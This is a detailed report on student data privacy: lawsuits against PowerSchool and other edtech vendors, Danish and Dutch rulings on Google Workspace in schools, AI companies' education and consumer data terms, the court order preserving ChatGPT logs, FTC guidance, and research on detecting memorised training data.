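More than 100 districts were pursuing legal action by June 2025, according to *Memphis School District Sues PowerSchool Over Data Breach* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Their contracts also allowed them to leave, but few could do so easily, because a district cannot run a school year without a student database, and moving years of records to a new one is slow and expensive. The Memphis school board voted unanimously to renew a $2.4 million contract with PowerSchool while the district was suing the company.

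Hagens Berman's *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), a plaintiffs' firm's case page updated in October 2026, still lists the litigation as active. PowerSchool's former shareholders have done better so far. Richards (2026), in *Claim your share of the $26.5M PowerSchool securities class action settlement*, describes a settlement for investors who held stock when the sale to Bain closed. The $26.5 million settlement is more than 50% larger than the Naviance fund, but it pays nothing to people whose records were stolen.

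### Texas and Canada

Texas sued PowerSchool in 2025, saying the breach exposed the records of 880,000 students and educators in the state. The lawsuit also mentions PowerSchool's advertising of the privacy pledge. Texas does not need to show that it signed a contract or that a student lost money, two issues that have troubled private plaintiffs.

Canada's privacy commissioner instead obtained a public letter of commitment from PowerSchool. The company promised specific deliverables by specific dates, according to The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*, which compares the letter with American practice. The standard contract with an American district does not require PowerSchool to give the district the same evidence.

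American districts could copy this approach, because a dated list of documents is easier to enforce than a promise of "industry standard" security. A district knows the vendor is late as soon as a report misses its due date, but it may discover that a vaguer promise was broken only after a theft. The letter concerns security, however, not the vendor's own use of the data.

### The claim that PowerSchool profits from student data

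Emily Cherkin, a Seattle author and former teacher, filed a class action in May 2024 over PowerSchool's ordinary business practices. According to ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms*, she alleges that PowerSchool collects data on millions of children and their parents, sells it to more than 100 "partners", and gives families too little information to consent.

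The accusation closest to AI is that PowerSchool predicts children's futures, such as whether they will go to college, and sells the predictions. A company needs past students' records to build a model that does this well, but the claim is about selling the predictions and does not depend on how PowerSchool trained the model.

PowerSchool told the court that the complaint "reads like a book report" on surveillance capitalism and cybercrime. It has called the allegations unfounded and says it acts only as a data processor for schools. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that districts own their data and that the company does not sell it.

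In March 2025, Judge James Donato let the case go ahead in part, Dworetzky (2025) reported in *San Francisco federal court allows lawsuit over the privacy of student data*. He kept the claims for invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, and dismissed those for deceit, unfair competition and larceny, with permission to try again. He wrote that if PowerSchool collected data for its own commercial benefit from work that children must do at school, this could plausibly be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". That reasoning would apply at least as well to a vendor that trained a commercial product on compulsory essays.

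Other judges may disagree. In February 2026 a federal judge in another part of California dismissed a suit that accused Renaissance Learning, Illuminate's owner, of collecting and disclosing student data without consent. The judge found that the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded any of their claims, which included invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026). Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four students in Spokane, Washington, have brought a similar case against Microsoft.

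These suits all raise the question of what a school can agree to on a family's behalf. IXL Learning, which sells online practice exercises, argued for the broadest school authority after parents sued it in 2024 over its collection of children's data. Its terms of service required private arbitration, and it argued that schools had accepted those terms as the parents' agents, because COPPA allows schools to consent to data collection in parents' place. A federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration. If IXL had won, a teacher could have waived parents' right to sue in court by clicking "I accept."

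### What private suits cost and why few concern training

The Naviance case settled after almost two and a half years, with no trial and no ruling on whether anyone broke the law. The parties held four rounds of mediation. The defendants produced more than 503,000 pages of documents, and Q.J.'s lawyer questioned five witnesses under oath. Cherkin's case has lasted longer. In the breach litigation, the plaintiffs needed more than a year to establish that most of their claims could proceed.

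No family could pay for this, so the lawyers work for a share of the proceeds, which could reach about $6 million in the Naviance case. Lawyers therefore have reason to choose cases with millions of potential claimants and a law that awards fixed sums without proof of financial loss, as wiretap laws often do. They would have very little reason to sue a small vendor that fine-tuned a grading model on essays from three districts.

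Plaintiffs also need evidence before they can demand any documents. Tracking code and thefts leave traces outside the vendor's servers, but training AI on student data usually does not, and a complaint that only guessed at it would probably fail. Breach suits are easier to plead. Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit* reports that a Florida judge let negligence and contract claims continue against Kaplan, an online education company, over a 2025 breach.

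Even if a plaintiff proved that a vendor had trained AI on student data, the vendor could point to a contract clause on product improvement or say that it had de-identified the data first. It would have no comparable clause to rely on if its database were stolen.

Doug Levin, who runs a non-profit on school cybersecurity, told K-12 Dive that the Naviance case is part of a broader trend of courts and regulators holding education companies to their privacy promises for the first time. He saw fewer successes in security cases, and is watching the PowerSchool breach litigation to see whether that changes.

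The wiretap claims may eventually offer a way to challenge AI training on student data. Judge Alonso allowed the California claim, following decisions that apply a test of whether an outside company was capable of using the recorded communications for its own purposes, even if the website hired it only to record them. An AI company that keeps students' conversations with a tutor and may train on them has that capability. One that must delete each conversation immediately and may not train on it looks much more like the vendor's tool. If other courts adopt this test, vendors will have their own reason to require zero retention and a training ban in their contracts with AI companies, even when schools don't ask for them.

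## Google's school contracts in Denmark and the Netherlands

Regulators in Denmark and the Netherlands objected to uses of pupils' data that Google's ordinary school terms allowed, whereas most of the American cases began with a theft or a leak. Google changed those terms while schools were still using its products.

### Controllers and processors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. A processor may act only on the controller's instructions.

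A school is normally the controller and its software company the processor. But a company that uses pupils' data to improve a product it offers to everyone is pursuing its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use. The school then needs a legal basis for giving data to another controller. Public schools usually rely on the tasks that national law gives them, so the question is whether those tasks include helping a company develop its software.

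### The ban in Helsingør

In 2019 a father in the Danish municipality of Helsingør (Elsinore) complained that his child had been given a YouTube account at school, according to DKNYT, a Danish news service. The municipality reported the matter to Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, which ordered the municipality to assess the risks.

On July 14, 2022, Datatilsynet banned the municipality from using Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, and Google Workspace for Education, a package of documents, email and classroom tools. The ban took effect immediately, and the municipality had until August 3 to stop using the products and delete data (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024, *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace*). *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), a summary from the European Data Protection Board,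 lists breaches concerning accountability, the choice of processor, the missing impact assessment and transfers outside the EU.

The ban lasted eight weeks. Datatilsynet suspended it on September 8, after Helsingør had identified uses that were unlawful or whose risks it had not properly assessed. The regulator instead ordered Helsingør to change its contract, map the data going to Google, update its impact assessment and set dates for fixing any remaining problems. By late October, 52 other municipalities had received the same orders.

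KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and KOMBIT, their joint IT company, answered for all 53 municipalities. The full answer arrived on June 30, 2023, almost eight months after the original deadline, with 32 attachments. It showed that Google was a processor only for content, such as pupils' documents, in Workspace and a Chrome add-on for schools. Google was the controller for data about how pupils used those products and for all data it collected through ChromeOS and the Chrome browser.

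The municipalities had no agreement with Google covering ChromeOS or the browser. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and these were between Google and the pupil or the pupil's parents. Children who had to use a school laptop therefore did so under consumer terms.

### The uses Datatilsynet refused

The main ruling came on January 30, 2024, in Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024). It allowed the municipalities to give Google pupils' data so that the company could deliver its services, keep them secure and reliable, communicate with customers and meet legal duties. It found no legal basis for giving Google the data for three other purposes:

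- maintaining and improving Workspace for Education, ChromeOS and the Chrome browser;
- measuring the performance of ChromeOS and the browser;
- developing new features and services in ChromeOS and the browser.

KL had argued that Danish school law expects computing to be part of every subject, and that teaching tools would go out of date if suppliers could not develop them. Datatilsynet agreed that the tools had to be developed further, but found no sign that parliament had meant schools to supply pupils' data for a company's general product development. The improvements also helped Google sell its products to other customers, and pupils had no choice about using the products.

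Google told KL that its engineers had no interest in individual users and studied large datasets in which a pseudonymous code replaced each user's identity. The authority accepted that this was less intrusive, but still treated the data as personal and did not allow this use. An American vendor might well have called similar data de-identified and used it freely.

KL also proposed that the municipalities justify only giving Google the data to run the service, while Google would answer for any further use. Datatilsynet rejected this because the contract terms already provided for the further uses, so the municipalities had to justify every purpose they knew about when they handed over the data. By the same reasoning, a school that accepted terms allowing AI training would have to justify handing over data for that purpose too.

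### The deal and the next ruling

Datatilsynet gave the municipalities until August 1, 2024, to comply. They could stop the data flows, persuade Google to give up the three uses, or wait for parliament to create a legal basis. Google would probably have to build a way to stop the flows. Ignoring the order could lead to a fine or up to six months in prison.

On March 1, eighteen representatives of trade bodies and companies, including Danish Industry and Microsoft's Danish subsidiary, published the vendors' case in an open letter, *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* ("We must find a way forward from the Chromebook case", 2024). Google did not sign it. The signatories stressed that the ruling did not concern individual children's essays or targeted marketing. They said suppliers used statistics to plan capacity and to decide, for example, whether a button should be on the left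 or the right. They feared the ruling would harm small Danish suppliers and public services outside schools, and asked politicians to consider changing the law.

This description of the data is fair, but it makes the ruling more significant for AI. If Danish school law does not let a company use pseudonymised usage statistics to improve its general products, it probably does not let a company train a general model on students' identifiable essays.

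The deadline also put pressure on schools. In an April letter, KL (2024) warned that it would soon have to advise 52 municipalities to plan the next school year without digital teaching materials, and that exams might be impossible in their existing form. Some politicians could have solved the problem by legalising the data use, but Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, argued against this at a parliamentary meeting in June. In his slides, included in Folketinget's *Rundbordsdrøftelse om Chromebook-sagen* (2024), he warned of a choice between privacy and public school.

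That month KL and Google reached an agreement under which Google gave up using the collected data for its own further purposes. Datatilsynet accepted on July 10 that this satisfied its order, but it attached conditions, which Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024), the justice minister's answer to a parliamentary question, sets out:

- Municipalities must switch off services that process data in countries without protection equivalent to the EU's.
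- Vague or secret terms must not prevent them from assessing the processor.
- They must be able to suspend the service if its terms change and they can no longer show that it is lawful.
- The contract must be clear enough for them to explain to pupils who handles the data, and how.

Eighteen months later, on January 29, 2026, Datatilsynet issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities over Google's subprocessors outside the EU, according to Goldschmieding (2026) in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, a column in a Nordic law journal. The authority also warned that any municipality that had not applied the settings KL specified was probably breaking the law. It said the municipalities could have avoided the entire affair by making the necessary assessments before they bought the products.

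On the same day it published guidance on contract clauses that let a processor send data outside the EU in special cases. A municipality that leaves an unclear clause in place may be taken to have accepted the transfers it permits, and could face criminal liability. The municipality should ask the processor what the clause means, then either tell the processor not to rely on it or have it removed. By comparison, a district that ignores a vendor's notice under the American standard agreement may have a new product added to its contract.

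### The Dutch negotiation

The Dutch had already confronted Google over many of the same issues. Their case began with a data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The consultancy Privacy Company completed it in July 2020 for the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and the University of Groningen.

The consultants found ten high risks and advised the universities not to use the product until Google had fixed them. Google listed 17 purposes for which it could use diagnostic data (data about how each person used the service), and it could change the list at any time. The universities could not solve this problem by asking for consent, because people who depend on a school or university are rarely free to refuse.

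SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, negotiated with Google for all of higher education. SIVON did the same for primary and secondary schools, and the central government held parallel talks. By February 2021 Google had agreed to use customers' content for only three purposes, not to use data from its core services for advertising or profiling, and to give the Dutch side the right to audit it. These concessions removed only two of the ten high risks.

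SURF and SIVON then asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. On May 31, the authority warned schools to stop using Workspace before the new school year began on August 21 if the high risks remained. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) reported that 52 percent of primary schools and 36 percent of secondary schools used Google's software, and many would have had to replace it over the summer. The education ministers announced an agreement on July 8.

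Nas and Terra (2021), in *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education*, describe the terms. Google became a processor for account and diagnostic data in the core Workspace services, and could use the data only when necessary for three purposes, which it could not change on its own:

1. to provide, maintain and improve the services a school subscribes to, including technical support;
2. to find and fix security threats, bugs and similar problems;
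3. to develop and deliver updates to those services, including related new functions.

Google also promised to publish more about its diagnostic data and subprocessors, give administrators a tool for inspecting stored data, and develop versions of ChromeOS and Chrome for which it would be a processor. It remained a controller for some business tasks, such as billing and detecting abuse, and for "Additional Services" such as YouTube. The American complaint about Google's privacy pledge concerned services of this kind. The consultants advised schools to block pupils' access to Additional Services.

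Google said it kept identifiable temporary logs for at most 63 days, then deleted them or moved them to long-term archives after removing or replacing identifiers. The archived logs could still contain pseudonymised data.

The Dutch terms let Google use pupils' data to improve Workspace, which the Danish authority later refused to allow. The Dutch side treated this as work done on the schools' instructions, because it was limited to services the schools had bought. However, improvements to Workspace also benefit Google's other customers, and the Dutch wording could cover training an AI writing feature for Workspace. The Danish municipalities got clearer language on content. In draft terms that KL submitted in 2023, Google ruled out using documents and other customer content to improve any of its products, including Workspace.

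### Checking the Dutch terms

In August 2021, Nas and Terra judged that the high risks had been sufficiently reduced. Their judgment relied partly on promises, because Google had until 2022 to deliver several of the measures. It also depended on schools, which had to change their settings, accept the new terms and carry out their own impact assessment, according to SIVON's *Continuing to use Google Workspace for Education* (2021).

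The audit right lets SURF, SIVON and the government compare Google's account of its data use with what it actually does, which a district cannot do under the American standard agreement. Administrators can help by using the inspection tool, but it shows only stored data. Google said it was not feasible to let them watch diagnostic data as it left a device.

In a later check for the central government, reviewers listed each of Google's promises and the action taken on it. For the limits on the purposes for which Google could use the data, they recorded that the contract itself had reduced the risk. This confirms that the government obtained the promised terms, but not that anyone traced how Google's engineers used the data.

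Better terms were also slow to reach other countries. After the Dutch talks, Google Cloud announced that it intended, with limited exceptions, to act as a processor for service data, its name for diagnostic data. The mapping that KL submitted in June 2023 still listed Google as the controller for service data, ChromeOS and Chrome in Danish schools.

### A pupil's request in Austria

A case about Microsoft 365 Education tested whether schools have the control that such contracts assign them. In 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a pupil who had asked to see the data held about them. Microsoft had referred the request to the school, which could provide little because it lacked access to most of the data.

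In October 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access, according to noyb, and ordered the company to provide the missing information and explain how it used data for its own business purposes. Microsoft said that the product met data protection standards and that schools could keep using it.

The ruling suggests that a regulator will disregard a contract's description of the school as the controller when only the vendor can answer a basic question about the data. It also gave a single pupil an enforceable claim against the vendor, which FERPA does not. But a full answer covers only that pupil's data, and the pupil may still not learn whether the company used it to train a model.

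### Regulators, joint buyers and contracts

The timing of the Dutch negotiations is the best evidence that the regulator's threat mattered. About seven months of joint negotiation removed two of the ten high risks, and Google agreed to measures on the other eight less than six weeks after the authority's warning. In Denmark, the 2022 orders led to documentation and some new limits on Google, but the company gave up using student data for product improvement only after the 2024 order set a date by which schools might have to stop using its products.

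The Dutch authority was still responding to work by joint buyers, SURF and SIVON, which brought it a detailed technical assessment and were already deep in negotiations with Google. Few individual schools could have paid for that assessment or persuaded Google to redesign its systems. In 2025, Norway's data protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, checked 50 municipalities and found that hundreds of digital tools had not been assessed well enough before schools used them. Several municipalities asked for more coordination.

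Contracts mattered least at the beginning, because the agreements the Danish municipalities had signed did not cover the operating system or the browser. They became useful once the other two had forced a change, because they put the new limits in writing. Even then, each municipality had to apply the settings and check the subprocessors itself, and the 2026 criticism shows that a good central agreement did not ensure that they did.

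The regulators directed their orders and warnings at schools, so pupils would have lost their software if Google had refused to make changes. Iceland's authority went further and fined the municipality of Kópavogur €19,907 over its use of Workspace for Education, according to EDPB's *Icelandic SA*. The threat of losing customers works when a vendor wants to keep a large group of schools, but it might have little effect on a company willing to lose a few.

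### Gemini

The Danish rulings concerned Workspace, ChromeOS and Chrome, and did not decide how schools may use Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Where Gemini falls under the same terms as Workspace, the promise not to improve products with customer content should cover a pupil's prompts and uploaded essays. A municipality would need to confirm this, because adding an AI feature can introduce new data flows and subprocessors. Google Cloud advises that customers may need an impact assessment for Workspace for Education, including its AI offerings.

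Teachers may also use AI tools that no municipality has contracted for. After many reports of breaches, the Danish authority, Datatilsynet, announced on December 1, 2026, that it would more closely scrutinize personal data that companies and public bodies unintentionally put into publicly available AI tools (*Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, 2026). The terms KL negotiated with Google do not apply if a teacher pastes a pupil's report into a public chatbot.

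## AI companies' own terms for schools and universities

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer AI assistants to schools and universities, and to anyone through personal accounts. None of the four companies trains its main models on education customers' chats by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use chats from personal accounts to improve their products unless the user opts out.

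### School accounts and personal accounts

OpenAI's privacy commitments to organisations, updated on January 8, 2026, cover ChatGPT Edu (its main education product), ChatGPT for Teachers and the API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the retention period for each plan. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective October 8, 2025, apply to individuals, while Claude for Education is covered by separate commercial terms.

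In August 2024, Google promised not to use school accounts' chats with its Gemini assistant to improve AI models (Google, 2024). Microsoft makes a similar promise about Copilot Chat on a 2026 support page. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*, a third-party summary of Google's terms, human reviewers may read a sample of chats from personal Gemini accounts.

| Account | Training on chats | Retention and human review |
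|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu | Not by default | Administrators set the period; deleted chats go within 30 days; contractors may review samples that OpenAI's models flag |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude for Education | No; exempt from Anthropic's 2025 change | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with temporary exceptions |
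| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years with training, 30 days without; five years for feedback either way |
| Gemini, school account | No | Administrators can set the period; no human review |
| Gemini, personal account | Google may use chats to improve its services | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Copilot, school account | Not for foundation models | The school sets the period |

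OpenAI and Google both qualify their promises not to train on customers' data. OpenAI's promise applies "by default", so an organisation can agree to share its data. Google says in its general privacy guide for Workspace that it will not use customers' content to train generative AI outside their own domain "without permission". This wording would allow Google to use a district's content to train a model for that district alone, or to train any model if someone with authority agrees. Google is stricter about NotebookLM, a tool for working with uploaded documents. In its education FAQ, it rules out both human review and training for school accounts.

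Microsoft does not train foundation models, the large general models behind Copilot, on customers' prompts and answers. It may train its other AI models on them if the administrator of the organisation's account opts in. An administrator could do this without asking students or parents, but FERPA's limits on reuse would still bind the district.

OpenAI lets customers control data retention in ChatGPT Edu but does not list ChatGPT for Teachers among the products with that control. A district whose teachers use ChatGPT for Teachers may therefore be unable to set one deletion date for all of them.

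A school's protection under Google's terms has also depended on how Google classified the product. In August 2024 Gemini was still an Additional Service, like YouTube, so it fell outside the main school terms. Google added the no-training promise for staff and adult students, and said it would do the same for teenagers. Gemini later became a core service under the Workspace for Education terms, first for some editions, according to Google's *The Gemini app will offer enterprise-grade data protection*. A district that assessed Gemini in 2024 may have relied on terms that no longer apply.

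Schools have few ways to check how the companies carry out these promises. OpenAI cites a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's security controls, but this would not normally cover model training. Microsoft logs prompts and answers for its customers, which helps a university investigate its own users but not Microsoft. Only the Dutch schools and universities have gone further, by negotiating a right to audit Google. Subprocessors are even harder to track, as the Danish municipalities' trouble with Google's subprocessors showed.

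A company can also change a web page much more easily than a signed agreement. Even a new product name can cause confusion. When Microsoft renamed Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as Microsoft Copilot Chat, it said that data protection had not changed, but a district whose contract lists products by name would have to confirm that the contract covers the new name. A signed agreement can also include stricter terms, such as those teachers' unions negotiated in 2026.

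### When a teacher uses a personal account

Until 2025 Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats. It deleted them within 30 days unless a law or policy required it to keep them longer, and it could keep them for up to two years if it had flagged them as breaking its rules. In August 2025 it announced it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report. Business and education customers kept their existing terms.

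The change also extended how long Anthropic keeps chats from users who allow training, from 30 days to five years. The limit is still 30 days for users who refuse. Anthropic keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years in either case, so if a teacher who has refused training rates an answer about a student's essay, Anthropic may still have some of that exchange when the student leaves school.

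When a teacher pastes a ninth-grader's essay into a personal Claude account to get comments, the contract that applies is between the teacher and Anthropic. The district cannot tell Anthropic to delete the essay, limit its use or not train on it, and therefore lacks the direct control that the school-official exception requires. If the essay identifies the student, the school has probably disclosed an education record unlawfully.

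Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These may catch a name or a phone number, but are less likely to catch a story that anyone in the town would recognise. The teacher can delete the conversation, and Anthropic will then not use it for future training. The district cannot delete it, and loses any influence over the account when the teacher leaves.

On the blog mguhlin, an education technology specialist in Texas checked Anthropic's consumer privacy policy against a checklist for schools. The review rated the policy reasonably strong for adult staff but did not approve student use without a separate district agreement. It also noted that Anthropic does not direct its services to people under 18. The review was informal, but its conclusion about students follows from the exception's conditions.

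Many teachers have both a school account and a personal one for what looks like the same Google or Microsoft assistant, so the risk is easy to miss. Microsoft's protection applies when the user signs in with a work or school account. The free consumer version of Copilot has different terms, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Microsoft 365 Copilot train on your data?*. A teacher signed in to the wrong account could paste in the same report and get a similar answer, but the school's terms would not apply.

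Anthropic kept the same division in the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, that version applied only to consumer accounts and added details about longer tasks and connected apps. A teacher who connects a personal Claude account to an email inbox or a document folder could expose far more student data than by pasting in one essay.

### How the terms reach classroom products

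A company that builds a classroom product on one of these models accepts the AI company's business terms and makes its own promises to schools, which should be consistent with those terms. For example, OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days, so a vendor without a zero-retention arrangement cannot truthfully promise that OpenAI deletes student essays immediately.

As OpenAI's customer, the vendor decides whether to opt in to sharing data for training, and a school can prevent this only through its own contract with the vendor. OpenAI promises that only the customer can use its custom model. If a vendor fine-tunes a model on a district's essays, that promise protects the vendor, and the district has no claim to the model unless its contract provides one.

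Organisations can also drop qualifications when they repeat these promises. Sonoma State University's *How does OpenAI ensure data privacy and security for educational institutions?* states that OpenAI commits not to train on users' conversations, but omits "by default". UW-Green Bay's *Microsoft Copilot* states that Microsoft never trains AI models on users' data, without mentioning that an administrator can opt in for some models. Both statements may be true in practice if the universities signed stricter agreements or never opted in, but neither page tells students that the university might be able to change the rule.

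OpenAI's safety checks raise a harder problem for vendors. OpenAI may run business customers' data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to better understand how people use its services, according to an OpenAI FAQ captured on July 26, 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that records versions of companies' terms. Scanning for abuse is arguably part of running the service, but studying how people use it looks more like a purpose of OpenAI's own.

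Such a purpose could breach the limits on use that the National Data Privacy Agreement requires vendors to pass on to their subprocessors. The vendor could reply that OpenAI studies totals, not individual students, but the district could not judge that answer without knowing what the classifiers record. Microsoft sets a clearer limit for its Study and Learn Agent, an AI tool for students. It may collect basic telemetry, such as how often people use a feature, but not the content of conversations, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent*.

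A district can ask a vendor to show that OpenAI has approved it for zero retention, to name the features the approval covers, and to confirm in writing that it has not opted in to training. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a vendor has opted in.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court order overrides a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to build their AI models. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and by January 2026 a federal court in Manhattan was handling 16 of them together.

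The publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to save and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

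The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to people, businesses, governments and educational institutions. The judge refused, but said at a hearing on May 27 that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

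*Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* (Belanger, 2025) reports that two ChatGPT users tried and failed to join the case to oppose the order. On June 26, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

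Whether OpenAI had to keep a student's work depended on the type of account:

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| The API without zero retention | The API with zero retention |

A university student who deleted a chat in ChatGPT Edu could expect it to disappear within 30 days, but if the student used a free account, OpenAI had to keep the chat. OpenAI also had to keep data from a writing tutor built on its ordinary API, even if a district had signed a strict data agreement with the tutor's maker and ordered it to delete everything. The vendor could truthfully certify that it had deleted its own copies while OpenAI still held the answers. Zero retention avoided this problem because OpenAI did not store the data in the first place.

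OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The company must still keep the logs it had already set apart, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers named, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The stipulation sets no date for deleting the logs already set apart, so chats that American students thought they had deleted in the summer of 2025 may be kept as long as the lawsuit lasts.

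OpenAI said in October 2025 that the saved data dated from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not giving the data to the publishers at that time. Separately, the court made OpenAI hand over a large sample of other logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to provide only chats that involved the publishers' works.

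Judge Stein rejected this on January 5, 2026, and upheld an order for the full 20 million. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that he considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and limits on who could see the chats. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from wiretapped people because the users submitted their messages voluntarily. That reasoning fits less well if a school requires a student to use a chatbot, a situation the ruling did not address.

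OpenAI complied. According to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it removed or masked personal information and restricted the publishers' ability to copy the chats. OpenAI also reported that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million of its own users' conversations in litigation. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over another 88 million anonymised conversations, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles.

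Deleting logs can also create legal trouble. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the accusations included deleting ChatGPT conversations. A company in a lawsuit can therefore face claims from its users for keeping chats and from its opponents for deleting them. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

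A district's contract cannot override such an order, but it can reduce the data a court could reach by requiring zero retention from the vendor's AI provider. It can also require the vendor to notify the district promptly if a court order delays a promised deletion.

### The FTC's warnings about training and changed terms

The FTC has more direct power over a company that breaks its promises by choice. In January 2024 it warned companies that host AI models and sell access to them, such as those behind classroom chatbots, that they may break the law if they promise not to train on customers' data and then do so, whether "directly or through workarounds". The warning covered promises in advertisements, website terms and online marketplaces as well as signed contracts. It also covered leaving out facts that would matter to a buyer.

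FTC enforcement could help schools that have no contract with the AI company. If OpenAI broke its promise to a vendor not to train on students' essays, the district could sue only the vendor, but the FTC could act against OpenAI. The agency also pointed to its earlier orders requiring companies to delete models.

The following month, the FTC said that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data customers have already provided may be unfair or deceptive. It cited the 2004 Gateway Learning case and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of businesses it could share data with. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), advised clients that they need prominent notice or consent before making such a change.

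Anthropic announced its 2025 change and let users refuse it, but an opt-out may not meet the FTC's standard. In its January post, the FTC called for "affirmative express consent" before a company uses data for a new purpose. Whether Anthropic met that standard depends partly on whether it applied the change to old chats and on how clearly it presented the choice.

Both documents are FTC staff blog posts that explain how the agency interprets existing law and do not create new rules. The FTC does not appear to have since accused an AI model company of training on customers' data in breach of a promise. If it did, demanding the deletion of a general model with hundreds of millions of users because it was trained partly on a vendor's student essays would be a far bigger step than the deletion it secured from Edmodo, and a court might consider it excessive.

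An FTC investigation now touches on these promises. On October 14, 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. The demands mainly concern safety incidents but also cover marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency has not publicly accused either company of breaking a promise about training or retention.

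## Whether training on student data can be detected or undone

A district or regulator that suspects a vendor of training on student essays can look for evidence in the vendor's files, which outsiders seldom see, or in the model. A model responds differently to texts it was trained on. Researchers have spent ten years developing tests for this difference, but large language models have proved hard to test.

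### How a model memorises text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. During training, software adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the training data contains several copies of an essay, or the software goes through the data several times, the model may come to assign a high probability to the essay's exact wording.

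Researchers call this memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as encoding specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a sequence. Researchers commonly test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether it produces the other 50.

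Some models memorise a great deal of text from their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books, although memorisation varied widely between books and models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered near-verbatim text from commercial products, and the researchers did not have to bypass the safeguards of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 to do so.

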